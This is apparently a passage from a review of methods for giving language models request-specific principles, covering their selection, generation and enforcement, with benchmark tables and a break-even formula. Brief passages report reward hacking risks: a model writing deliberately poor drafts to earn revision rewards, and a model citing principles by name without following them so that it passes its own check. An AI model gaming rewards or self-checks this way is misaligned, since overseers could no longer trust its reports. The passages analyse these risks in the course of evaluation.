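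Specific criteria can still be useful. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared criteria of different breadth on health questions for which physicians had written criteria. Judges distinguished good answers from bad ones most accurately when they used the physicians' criteria for the individual question. With broader criteria, such as completeness, they often credited both answers, which led to ties. The answers were somewhat easy to tell apart, because the bad ones came from a model that had followed criteria for unrelated questions. Still, the result suggests that the weakness in SPRI's rubrics comes from who writes them rather than from how specific they are.

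### Training data for truthfulness

The third test used SPRI to generate answers for training other models. Llama-3-70B produced about 10,000 answers to questions from one dataset and 50,000 to questions from another, each guided by principles written for that question. Zhan and colleagues trained six small models on each set and tested them on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. In all 12 cases, models trained on SPRI's answers scored higher than those trained on answers produced in several other ways, beating the best alternative by 0.7 to 3.8 percentage points.

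This is the most consistent result in the paper, and its seeds were the six default principles rather than expert texts. However, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 66.1% before this training and between 56% and 58% after it, so training on SPRI's answers was better than training on the alternatives but worse than no further training. The trained models also received no principles during the test. The result therefore shows that situated principles can improve training data, but gives only indirect evidence of their value when a model is answering.

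When Llama-3-70B used the six default principles directly to write training answers, the trained models scored higher than with plain answers in 8 of the 12 cases. This was surprising because the same principles had made the emotional-support replies much worse. They may have helped here because several of them are about balance and caution, which suit questions that contain a false assumption. Whether a principle is irrelevant therefore depends on the task as well as the principle's subject.

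### A separate model that writes norms

In SPRI, the same model writes the principles and the answer. NormCraft, which Zhang and colleagues compared with a retrieval baseline, uses a separate model for each. A *norm writer* reads the request and writes up to three relevant cultural norms. An answering model, which the researchers leave unchanged, then receives the request and these norms. In their opening example, a person asks for advice about sunscreen, and a norm about modest clothing leads the answering model to suggest suitable clothes as well.

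The researchers trained the norm writer, a 9-billion-parameter (9B) version of Qwen3.5, on 1,290 short scenes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenes, basing them on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. For many norms, it wrote one scene in which a person has yet to act, one in which they follow the norm and one in which they break it. If the norm is to take off one's shoes in a host's home, for example, a visitor might hesitate at the door, leave their shoes there or walk in wearing them. The norm writer learned to state the same norm for all three scenes, so that it would not mistake what people do for what others expect of them.

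The main test used 483 questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark that supplies a reference norm for each question. The answering model was a 4B version of Qwen3.5. An LLM judge counted the normative claims n in each reply and the number m that matched the reference norm. Over N replies, the two measures are

Coverage = (1/N) Σ 1[m > 0]

Faithfulness = (1/N) Σ m / max(n, 1)

where 1[m > 0] is 1 if at least one claim matches and 0 otherwise. Suppose a reply makes five normative claims and one matches. It counts fully towards coverage, but its faithfulness is only 0.2. A reply can therefore improve its chance of coverage by mentioning many norms, at a cost in faithfulness.

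Zhang and colleagues used the same measures on 1,885 questions from CultureBank, a collection of cultural practices described on TikTok and Reddit. The table gives the results in percent.

| Guidance for the 4B answering model | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld faithfulness | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 |
| Three norms retrieved by shared words | 50.9 | 30.8 | 45.3 | 13.5 |
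| Three norms retrieved by embeddings | 49.1 | 27.8 | 50.1 | 15.4 |
| Norms from an untrained 4B writer | 75.4 | 47.3 | 69.8 | 18.9 |
| Norms from an untrained 9B writer | 72.7 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 18.6 |
| Norms from an untrained 9B writer with three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 | 74.9 | 23.7 |
| Norms from the trained 9B writer | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 |

On SafeWorld, the trained writer raised coverage by 24.4 points. The untrained 9B writer raised it by 20.3, so training added only 4.1. Training contributed more to faithfulness, adding 9.8 of the 21.5 points gained.

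### Where the gain comes from

Written norms improved coverage even when the writer was no larger than the answering model. An untrained 4B model raised its own coverage by 23 points by writing norms for itself, and a trained 9B writer raised the coverage of a 27B answering model by 13.5 points. Help from a larger model is therefore not the main cause of the gains. The size of the writer does have some effect. An untrained 27B writer brought coverage to 80.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest writer in the study on this measure, brought it to 84.3%.

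If the 4B model had already learned the norms, it may have left them out of its direct answers because people asked about a practical problem and it answered only that. Writing principles in a separate step makes it write about customs before it addresses the problem.

A less flattering explanation may be that the writer's prompts often reveal that someone has broken a norm. For 291 of the SafeWorld questions, the writer's instructions are to identify which norm the described conduct violates, and for another 116, to explain the violated norms. The writer therefore gets this hint in 84% of cases, while the answering model without guidance does not. A deployed system would not have this information about a new request.

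Another condition in the study suggests how much the hint could matter. The 4B model was instructed to consider cultural issues but not to invent a conflict, and it wrote a short analysis of the question before answering. Coverage was 57.6%, compared with 75.4% when the same model wrote norms under the hinted instructions. The two prompts differ in other ways, so the hint may not explain the whole difference. The study doesn't include the simple control of telling the unguided model that the situation involves a violated norm.

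### Why retrieved norms lowered the score

Retrieval reduced coverage slightly on SafeWorld and by more than 30 points on CultureBank. The library consisted of the 2,016 norms from the writer's training data. This is only about 16 for each country or region, so the library will often have had nothing on the practice in question. The search returned three norms anyway, sometimes perhaps about another country. The prompts warned the model that the retrieved norms might be wrong or irrelevant, but a 4B model may not be good at ignoring those that were.

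Zhang and colleagues chose this library to test whether the trained writer merely repeated norms from its training. The results suggest that it did not, since direct access to the same norms did not help. They are much weaker evidence about retrieval in general, because a library with thousands of norms per country and a country filter could perform quite differently. The study also has no oracle condition, in which the answering model receives the reference norm, so it is unknown how close either approach came to the best possible score.

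On CultureBank, the answering model had good coverage without any help, and the untrained writers lowered it. The likely reason is that CultureBank replies could be about six times as long as SafeWorld replies, which had to be four to eight sentences. A long reply mentions many customs, and one of them often matches the reference. The low faithfulness of unguided replies, 17.2%, fits this explanation. Supplying three norms probably limits the reply to fewer customs, which lowers coverage if the norms are the wrong ones.

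The scoring rules also differed when a writer's output did not have the required format. On SafeWorld, the answering model replied without norms, while on CultureBank the output scored zero. Part of the trained writer's advantage on CultureBank may therefore come from learning the format. The CultureBank instructions also contained no hint about a violated norm. Under these conditions, the trained writer's norms raised faithfulness by 10.9 points and left coverage almost unchanged. This benefit is smaller than on SafeWorld, but perhaps more realistic.

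### What people found in 50 scenarios

Two people scored replies to 50 SafeWorld scenarios without knowing which system had written each reply. They found 51% coverage without norms and 73% with norms from the trained writer. The 95% interval for the difference is 9 to 35 points, so the LLM judge is not the only evidence that written norms help.

The benefit of training the writer is less certain. The untrained writer with three examples scored slightly higher than the trained one on coverage (75% vs. 73%) and faithfulness (47.6% vs. 45.8%). These differences could easily be due to chance, and on all 483 questions the LLM judge preferred the trained writer. Still, a developer who wants written norms could start with three good examples, since this evidence gives little reason to expect much more coverage from training.

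The two people compared the replies with the benchmark's reference norms, the same ones that the judge used. Their scores show that the replies mention those norms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't show whether the communities concerned endorse the norms or whether the advice helps the person who asked.

### Fit or endorsed origin

Principles can be written for any request, including those that no library anticipated, and can combine several concerns in one instruction. NormCraft shows that writing principles can considerably improve answers where a small library fails. SPRI's results are weaker, but its example of the person without friends or family shows how a text written for many people can miss an individual's circumstances.

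A retrieved principle has the advantage of a known origin. If someone objects to an answer that follows a Chinese law from OPO's library, the operator can point to the article of that law. If the answer follows a values card from the moral graph, the operator can point to the participants who wrote the card and judged it wiser than another. A principle written for the request can be just as easy to read, but the operator can trace it only to a model and its prompt.

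In the dementia example, the written principle rules out inventing where the wife is, which follows from honesty, and making the father learn of her death again, which follows from comfort. But nothing in the library establishes that avoiding the subject of her death is acceptably honest. The writer added that judgment itself, and nobody endorsed it, although it is the most useful part of the principle.

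A request can also influence principles written for it more easily than stored ones. Suppose the person had written: "I've decided to tell him she is out shopping. Help me make it convincing." A writer meant to be useful might produce the principle "Help the person keep the story consistent", and a critic that scores usefulness might approve it. The stored honesty rule would stay the same however the person phrased the request, although a selector might fail to retrieve it. Neither SPRI's tests nor NormCraft's include requests worded to steer the writer this way.

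Retrieval has less of an advantage than it seems, however, if the endorsement does not cover the case. People who approved a card while thinking about abortion did not approve its use for a father with dementia, so only the card's text can be traced to their approval, not its application to this case.

Combining retrieval and generation may preserve some of the benefits of each. In *RubricRAG*, a program retrieves the health questions most similar to a new one, and a model reads the criteria physicians wrote for those questions before writing new ones. Dhole found that the resulting criteria were closer to physicians' own than criteria written without examples. SPRI's results with human-written seeds also suggest that models write better guidance when they can see some that people wrote. The three examples given to NormCraft's writer helped too, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written them.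 A model may still depart from good examples, so their writers' approval of them does not extend to the guidance the model produces.

A stricter arrangement would require the model writing the principles to name the stored principles it is applying and mark whatever it adds. In the dementia case, the record would list honesty and comfort as sources and the decision not to mention the death as an addition. Reviewers could then focus on the additions and ask the people affected whether to add the recurring ones to the library. Neither SPRI nor NormCraft keeps such a record, and a model might misreport its sources, so the arrangement would need testing.

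## Making the model use the principles it is given

Even with a good principle in the prompt, the model may give a bad answer because it doesn't follow the principle. In the dementia example, the model could be given the principle about responding to the father's longing and still suggest telling him that his wife is out shopping. Developers can try to prevent this by changing how and when the prompt presents the principle, shifting the probabilities of words as the model writes, or checking and revising the draft.

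### Rules that reach the prompt but not the answer

When an answer breaks a rule, the model may have ignored the rule or never received it. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, separate these cases for memory systems, which store information from past conversations and retrieve it later. One of their tasks places a conditional rule in a short essay, for instance that a man called Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. The question is whether he would draw one after meditating. A judge model then checks four things in order:

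1. whether the memory contains any trace of the rule
2. whether the stored version still includes the condition
3. whether the search returned it
4. whether the answering model, having received it, answered correctly

Only a failure at the fourth check means that the model had the rule and did not apply it. Garg and colleagues report that such failures were infrequent. The task has 100 questions with the rule in one sentence and 100 with the rule spread over three. GPT-5 mini was both the answering model and the judge, and its diagnoses matched human labels in 98.4% of 364 cases.

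This is weak evidence about principles, because the test made the rules easy to apply. Each question was directly about the rule and needed only a yes or no, whereas a principle about how to answer has to shape a whole reply to a request that doesn't mention it.

*Reflect* provides more direct evidence. It put a list of principles into the prompt and had an LLM judge score each answer from 1 to 5 on every principle, counting a 1 or 2 as a violation. GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, violated about one principle per answer on average, whether the list had ten principles or twelve. The older Claude 3.5 Haiku violated between five and six per answer with the list of twelve.

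The researchers deliberately chose unusual principles, such as including postcolonial critiques or considering the consequences for seven generations. When the list contained only honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4.1 mini's violation rate was 0.27%. So models seem to neglect mainly the principles that their training did not already instil. Situated principles will often fall into this group, because there is little point in adding one the model would follow anyway.

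### Wording and timing

In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) study how to present rules to *agents*, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as databases. Their system stores corrections from earlier sessions and applies them in new ones. For example, a user who once asked for "USD" next to amounts of money should not have to ask again.

They tested the system on their own benchmark of 71 scenarios from financial analysis and customer support. Each scenario supplies corrections from work on one company and then sets a task about another. The agent is always Claude Opus 4.7 with the same tools, so only the added guidance differs. GPT-4 scores compliance against a rubric, and the scores are averaged over five runs. The table compares five versions of the system.

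| Version | Guidance that the agent receives | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval | Raw passages from old sessions that resemble the request | 55% |
| Annotated passages | Passages with less conversational filler, and figures on how often users corrected each kind of action | 63% |
| Linked records | Corrections linked to people, subjects and evidence, with a further search after each tool call | 70% |
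| Self-assessment | The same, plus instructions that a model wrote from the agent's own failed tool calls | 82% |
| Full system | Instructions written from both corrections and failures, delivered when they apply | 95% |

The full system also added about a tenth as much text as naive retrieval. Two existing memory systems that store facts reached 12–15%, and two that learn procedures from past sessions reached 34–49%.

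Wording seems to affect whether the agent follows guidance. In the self-assessment version, it reliably followed instructions written from its failures but often ignored users' corrections, which it received as raw text. The full system therefore has a model rewrite the corrections as direct instructions, keeping conditions such as "for enterprise clients". However, the instructions written from failures also appeared in every prompt under a heading that called them mandatory, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

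If this finding extends to values, it matters for values cards, which list things to attend to rather than things to do. A developer might have to rewrite "the feeling behind the question" as "Respond to the feeling behind his question before anything else". The answering model might follow the new wording more reliably, but people would have endorsed only the original.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor also found that similarity search misses formatting rules because they share no subject with the request. For example, a rule about writing "USD" next to amounts does not resemble a question about a company called Beta. Their system labels each rule as format or content and delivers all format rules at the start of every task, without searching. Similarly, the plain formatting principle in the dementia library had the lowest similarity score.

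Other rules depend on information that appears only during the task. Suppose a rule requires a certain revenue measure for enterprise clients, and the request names a client but not its type. Nothing shows that the rule applies until a tool returns the client's record. The system therefore gives each rule a *trigger*, the point in the original session where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. Between tool calls, a program compares the request and all tool calls and results so far with the stored triggers, then adds the matching rules to the system prompt. Repeating the search could also help with the chained rules that TAG misses.

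The 95% figure calls for caution because the same two people designed the system and the benchmark. The benchmark's categories, such as conditional activation and scope precision, closely match the problems they built the system to solve. The gain from 82% to 95% combines the effects of new wording, triggers and a way of settling conflicts between rules, so the two scores don't show how much timing contributed. Most of the rules concern working habits, which are easier to check than whether an answer consoled someone well.

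### Shifting the model's word choices

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token and choosing one. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, change these probabilities. Their method, OPAD, computes them once with the principle in the prompt and once without it, then favours the tokens that the principle made more likely. It first calculates a reward,

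r_t = Σ log [π(y_s | x, c, y_<s) / π(y_s | x, y_<s)], summed over s = t−1 and s = t

and then a new probability for each candidate token,

p(y_t | x, c, y_<t) = π(y_t | x, c, y_<t) × exp(r_t / β) / Z

Here x is the request, c the principle, y_t the token at position t, y_<t the tokens before it, and π the model's original probability. Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and a smaller β gives the principle more influence. The reward also covers the previous token, but the model has already chosen that one. Its term is therefore the same for every candidate and cancels out, which leaves

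p ∝ π_with × (π_with / π_without)^(1/β)

Suppose the draft for the dementia request has reached "When he asks where she is, you could", and the model is choosing among three words. The principle is the one about responding to the father's longing. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Next word | Likely continuation | Without the principle | With the principle | OPAD, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
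| say | that she is out | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| remind | him that she died | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| talk | about her with him | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

For "talk", the calculation is 0.30 × (0.30 / 0.10) = 0.90. Dividing by the total of 1.445 gives a probability of 0.62. Putting the principle in the prompt tripled the probability of "talk" but left "say" as the most likely word, whereas OPAD makes "talk" the most likely.

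OPAD assumes that the model already knows enough to answer well and that the principle matches what people want. If a selector had returned a principle about medical caution instead, OPAD would have pushed the answer further towards recommending a doctor. Good selection matters more when the principle is amplified, because a wrong choice then has a larger effect on the answer.

Zhu and colleagues tested OPAD with two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on dialogue, summarisation and requests with personal or subject-specific preferences. They report that it performed as well as or better than leading alternatives. Both models date from 2023, and OPAD may improve newer models less if they already follow prompts closely. OPAD also roughly doubles the computation per token and needs access to the model's probabilities, so deployers cannot use it with commercial models that only return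 text.

### Rating and revising the draft

Checking the finished draft requires only ordinary prompts. The procedure in *Reflect* has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer with all the principles in its prompt.
2. The same model rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle.
3. If every score is at least 3, the draft becomes the answer.
4. If not, the model criticises the draft on the low-scoring principles and rewrites it.

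The last step takes a single call, and the experiments used one round, whereas SPRI's critique loop allows up to four. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of two datasets, with a separate list of principles for each dataset. Most of the prompts were designed to provoke bad answers.

| Principles | Model | Average score, draft | Average score, final | Violations, draft | Violations, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
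| Twelve | GPT-4.1 mini | 4.55 | 4.65 | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| Twelve | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.90 | 4.16 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| Twelve | Mistral-7B | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Ten | GPT-4.1 mini | 4.22 | 4.60 | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Ten | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.94 | 4.41 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Ten | Mistral-7B | 3.96 | 4.18 | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Every improvement is statistically significant. The benefit is clearer in the violation rates than in the averages. With twelve principles, GPT-4.1 mini's average rose by 0.10, but its violations fell by more than half. Stronger models had less to gain. The full-sized GPT-4.1 improved by 0.07 points, while the small GPT-4.1 nano improved by 0.51.

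In a check with 50 people, the judge agreed with them on whether an answer violated a principle in 81% of cases for one list and 89% for the other. The participants agreed with one another about as often.

With the twelve principles, GPT-4.1 mini used an average of 3,717 tokens per request, five times as many as for the draft alone. With only honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, it used 3.7 times as many as for the draft, although there was almost nothing to correct. The violation rate fell from 0.27% to 0.20%, which would be a drop from four violations to three if this test also used 500 prompts.

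The researchers also adapted Self-Refine, an earlier method of repeated feedback and revision, to the same principles. They describe its violation rates as comparable, but its rate on the twelve principles was 1.4%, less than half the 3.5% in the table. It needed 28 times as many tokens as the draft, so a developer would have to decide whether fewer violations justify the extra tokens.

A published example shows how revision can make an answer worse. A parent is planning to use an allowance to motivate a child to do chores. One of the ten principles calls for major events from U.S. history, and the model gives its sensible draft a 1 on that principle. The revised answer brings up the Great Depression and suggests using the Underground Railroad to illustrate responsibility and teamwork. The rating scale has no option for principles that don't apply, so the model treats a reasonable omission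 as a failure. Selecting principles beforehand could prevent this, but if the selector chooses an unsuitable one, the model will still revise the answer to follow it.

Developers can avoid revising every answer by training the model on revised answers. GPT-4.1 mini scored 1.68 on the twelve principles when its prompt did not mention them, and 4.60 after training on 1,664 revisions. But this builds one list into the model, which defeats the purpose of choosing principles for each request. Using a trained model inside the revision loop could also make the results worse. The researchers suspect that its drafts mentioned principles by name without following them, and so passed the model's own check.

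### Training a model to work with unfamiliar principles

Bell and colleagues train models to reflect on their answers instead of training them on a particular list of principles. A model trained with their method, Reflect-Reasoning, writes a draft, considers how well the draft meets the principles in the prompt, decides whether to keep or revise it, and writes any revision, all in one pass.

Training has two phases. In the first, the model learns the format from examples. The model wrote the drafts in these examples, and GPT-4.1 wrote the evaluations, critiques and revisions. In the second phase, which uses reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each request and learns from their scores. An attempt scores well if a judge prefers the revision to the draft and also prefers the draft to the untrained model's answer. Without the second comparison, the model could earn rewards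 by writing poor drafts that are easy to improve.

The team trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On general principles not seen in training, the trained models won 82.5–94.7% of comparisons against their untrained versions with the principles in the system prompt, and 66.8–86.9% against untrained versions prompted to critique and revise. Ties count as half a win. The table gives each model's win rates in percent, including on professional standards from finance and medicine, fields that the training did not cover.

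| Model | General, against prompted revision | Finance, against system prompt | Finance, against prompted revision | Medicine, against system prompt | Medicine, against prompted revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 66.8 | 70.2 | 68.1 | 84.2 | 76.4 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.5 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 88.6 | 86.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 82.2 | 62.7 | 57.2 | 82.9 | 79.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.0 | 51.5 | 58.5 | 63.0 | 59.9 |
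| Tulu-3-8B | 86.9 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 90.5 | 85.7 |

The team validated the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, by having 162 people compare a sample of the answers. The judge matched the human majority in 90–100% of cases across the three areas when the trained model was compared with a plain system prompt. It was much less reliable when the comparison was with prompted revision, as the next table shows. The table's last two columns give the trained model's win rate on the same comparisons.

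| Area | Judge matched human majority | Win rate, people | Win rate, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | 61% | 70% | 84% |
| Finance | 47% | 57% | 85% |
| Medicine | 56% | 69% | 90% |

People also preferred the trained model, but by a smaller margin, and in finance their preference could be due to chance. Training therefore probably adds less to prompted revision than the judge's preferences suggest.

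Part of the remaining advantage comes from revising more often. The trained models revised over 90% of their drafts, while the untrained ones revised between 21% and 99%. In cases where both revised, the larger Olmo model's win rate fell from 84.5% to 58.6% and the smaller one's fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, and neither is clearly above 50%. Tulu still won 82.9% of these cases, so for some models the revisions themselves improved.

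On the general principles, training lowered the rate of serious violations, again defined as scores of 1 or 2 on a principle, by 1.3 to 8.2 percentage points compared with a system prompt. Compared with prompted revision, it lowered the rate by 2.7 to 5.4 points for four models and made no significant difference for Qwen. In finance and medicine, training led to significantly fewer serious violations than a system prompt only for Tulu and Mistral.

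The team also tested the models on law but left these results out of their main findings because they doubted the judge's verdicts on legal answers. The judge preferred the trained Qwen to the system prompt in only 16% of comparisons with a list of 12 legal principles, and in 49% with the full list of 53. In a small sample of answers written with the shorter list, people preferred the trained model to both alternatives.

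The trained models used about 60% as many tokens as prompted revision, mainly because they needed shorter instructions. However, they wrote more, and providers often charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. Their final answers were also about twice as long on average.

None of these tests involved selecting principles to suit the request, so in the earlier notation S did not depend on x. Each training request came with 8 to 15 principles drawn at random from a pool of 125, and the finance and medicine tests used one fixed list per field. The results therefore measure how well a model uses the principles it receives, whether or not they suit the request. They do not show how well the training carries over to prompts with only two or three situated principles.

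Training can make a model apply a principle too widely, as results on the bias test BBQ show. BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. The text given with each question contains the answer only half of the time, and otherwise the correct answer is "unknown". One list of principles included an instruction to choose "unknown" when the text did not settle the question. With this list, the untrained model answered 48.8% of the answerable questions correctly, and the trained model only 5.4%. The trained model chose "unknown" even when the text settled the question.

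### Editing a draft to match earlier conversations

A system can show the model conversations in which others followed a principle instead of stating the principle. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija et al., 2026) tests whether models can learn norms this way. A small model joins two others that are debating difficult exam questions. The group follows a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", and shares its reasoning only with those who do the same. A newcomer that breaks the norm receives "No response." The researchers used 48 arbitrary norms so that the models could not know them from training.

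Giving the newcomer a record of its last ten debates was not enough. Even a version based on the much stronger Claude Sonnet largely failed to follow the norms. The researchers then added a *normative module*, a separate step that edits the newcomer's draft before the group sees it. In the simplest form, a model rewrites the draft to be consistent with transcripts of the group's conversations. Another form infers the norm and states it in words before editing the draft. A third also compares accepted messages with rejected ones.

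The modules made newcomers follow the norms much more often, but results varied widely with the type of norm and the model doing the editing. Wynn and colleagues also gave the group habits unrelated to the norm, such as using a triangle symbol or the made-up word "velmish". The modules copied these too, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most. Looking at which messages the group had rejected reduced this copying but did not eliminate it. An explicit penalty for needless imitation did not eliminate it either.

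The norms in this experiment were arbitrary, so a model might do better with values it has already learned. Still, the results point to a risk for systems such as RAG-Pref, which retrieve example answers instead of principles. If every retrieved reply about dementia happened to suggest looking at photographs, the model might recommend photographs to someone whose father can no longer see. With a principle about responding to the father's longing, the model could suggest a song instead.

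## Selected principles against a fixed system prompt

Choosing principles for each request adds a step that can fail, so it needs to work better than the simpler option of giving the model the same text every time. Few of the studies so far test this. SPRI's default principles concerned unrelated subjects, OPO had no fixed prompt for comparison, and Reflect-Reasoning gave both sides of its comparison the same principles. Sun and colleagues did compare TAG with a prompt containing all the rules, and TAG did better by only a few cases.

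### A fair rival

A fair test compares selected principles with the best fixed prompt a developer could write from the same library. If the library is small, this prompt can contain all of it. The developer can also merge duplicates and decide in advance which principle takes priority when two conflict.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested this kind of editing by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite lists of 8 to 20 instructions, grouping them, merging overlaps and adding notes on precedence. The share of instructions that GPT-5-mini followed rose by 11.0 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose by 3.3. Sonnet showed no significant change. A developer needs to do this rewrite only once, not for every request. A selection step that outperforms an unedited list on a small model may therefore do worse than an edited list.

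The position of the principles can also distort the comparison. *Prompt Design at Scale* reports that moving the same lists of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash, and had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 5. If selected principles are placed next to the request and fixed ones in the system prompt, position alone could cause a difference of several points.

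Long conversations create a similar problem. In SEQUOR, a 2026 test that Kutomanov describes, models had to follow a requirement for 50 turns, and accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. Selecting principles at each turn shows them to the model again, but a program could just as easily repeat the fixed prompt.

### How many instructions a model can follow

A fixed prompt that holds the whole library gets longer as the library grows. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark that measures how compliance changes as instructions are added. Each of 20 models wrote business reports that had to include a list of 10 to 500 specified words, and a program counted the exact matches.

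When asked to include 250 listed words, OpenAI's o3 included 97.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.8%, Claude Sonnet 4 77.2% and GPT-4o 22.2%. As the list grew, some models stayed almost perfect up to a threshold, others declined steadily, and the weakest dropped sharply while the list was still short. With long lists, most errors were words left out altogether. The bias towards words at the start of the list was strongest at around 150 to 200 words.

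These figures are now out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a repeat of the test in May 2026. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, first reproduced the old curves for three models, with differences of up to about 10 points at 500 words. Newer models then included all 500 words, so the company extended the vocabulary to 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to omit words at around 750. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000, and GPT-5.5 included 99% at almost every length up to 5,000. Arize calls the work preliminary, and some models refused or produced no report at the highest counts.

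Including a word is about the easiest instruction possible, though. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, combined 36 kinds of constraint, such as avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs or making each sentence longer than the last. Fifteen models received between 1 and 12 of them at a time. The average share of constraints they met closely followed

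f(k) = 0.720 × 0.922^(k−1)

where k is the number of constraints. This gives 72% for one constraint, 61% for three and 29% for twelve. GPT-5.5 did best, but it met only 79.8% of the constraints across all list lengths. Constraints on structure deteriorated about twice as fast as those on wording. Planning the answer first did not help, and letting models correct their drafts made room for only one or two more constraints.

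Anand and Chattaraj found a similar decline with requests for advice. Their three models followed about 96% of instructions given one at a time. With twenty at once, Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Some of this decline was unavoidable, because the researchers drew the instructions at random from a set of 22, in which 15 of the 231 possible pairs contradict each other. For example, one instruction requires the answer to be valid JSON, a data format, which rules out the headings that others require. A prompt with 20 of the 22 instructions almost certainly contains contradictions.

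None of these tests measures how well a model follows three relevant principles among a hundred irrelevant ones, as it would have to if a fixed prompt contained a library of values. Two other studies suggest that irrelevant entries do some harm. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) examines agents that choose from libraries of *skills*, which are files of instructions for particular tasks. As the libraries grew, agents loaded fewer skills or none at all, even though the relevant ones were still available. Hiding only the irrelevant descriptions largely solved the problem.

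The other study, *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), examines files of standing instructions that programming agents receive at the start of every session. Agents followed conditional rules less often than direct instructions or rules that came with an explanation. A fixed prompt that holds a whole library of principles needs many conditions, such as "If someone is deciding whether to tell a painful truth, ...". A selector can check the condition beforehand and pass on only the direct instruction, which may be an advantage even when the list is short.

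### A break-even rule

Suppose a library has N principles, and one of them is needed for a request. A selector passes k principles to the answering model and includes the needed one with probability r. Let f(n) be the probability that the model follows the needed principle when the prompt contains n principles. Selection is better than showing the whole library when

r · f(k) > f(N)

or, equivalently, when r > f(N) / f(k).

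Suppose a library has about 250 entries. In one experiment reported in *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, a model picked the right skill 96–98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256, so let r be 0.64. On IFScale, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, followed 94% of instructions when it had 10 and 22.2% when it had 250. Selection then gives 0.64 × 0.94 = 0.60, compared with 0.22 for the fixed prompt.

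GPT-5.5 included every word even with 500 in the prompt, so f(k) and f(N) are both about 1. Selection then gives 0.64 × 1 = 0.64, which is worse than the fixed prompt's 1. Only the answering model differs between the two cases, although in practice a developer with access to GPT-5.5 could also use it to build a better selector.

The next table shows the lowest r at which selection would break even for other models and tests, using the share of instructions followed as an estimate of f.

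| Test | Model | Followed, short list | Followed, long list | Selector must find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% of 10 | 84.8% of 250 | 85% |
| Advice, Anand and Chattaraj | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.7% of 5 | 60.4% of 20 | 73% |
| Advice, Anand and Chattaraj | GPT-5-mini | 84.5% of 5 | 20.0% of 20 | 24% |
| Mixed constraints, Vasileva | Average of 15 models | 61% of 3 | 29% of 12 | 48% |

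The best models of 2026 may not need selection until a library has many hundreds of entries if the instructions are simple, but a dozen may be too many if the instructions are demanding and all apply at once. It is unknown where a library of values falls between these extremes. TAG's narrow lead over a prompt with more than a hundred rules suggests that the two sides of the inequality are close for a policy document of that size.

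The values of r in the worked example are probably optimistic. They come from *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), which tested invented skills with queries written to match exactly one skill each. Few requests about a parent with dementia would match a single principle so clearly. The model also chose from a list of the whole library in its prompt, so its accuracy fell for much the same reason that a fixed prompt gets worse. A selector of this kind partly reproduces the problem it is supposed to solve.

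Multiplying r by f(k) also assumes that whether the selector finds a principle is independent of how readily the model follows it. This may be false, because a concrete principle about medication is probably easier both to find and to follow than one about honesty. If so, the product understates how often selection succeeds. If an answer needs two principles, and success in finding and following each is independent of success with the other, both sides of the inequality are squared and the break-even point stays the same.

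The rule further counts every missed principle as a failure, although a model may act on a principle without seeing it. If g is the probability of this, the condition becomes

r · f(k) + (1 − r) · g > f(N)

If GPT-5.5 followed the needed principle 90% of the time without a reminder, selection would reach 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.96, and the fixed prompt's lead would shrink from 36 points to 4. Neither calculation accounts for the harm done by principles the selector wrongly includes.

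A developer can estimate these quantities from a few hundred requests that people have labeled with the needed principles. The selector's output on these requests gives r. Running the answering model with the needed principle among k principles, among N principles, and absent gives f(k), f(N), and g, respectively.

### General or detailed principles

A developer can also keep a fixed prompt short by making its principles more general. Kundu and colleagues found that the largest models generalised well from a single principle, but that more detailed constitutions gave finer control over specific kinds of harm. These were training experiments from 2023, so they do not settle what a prompt should contain today.

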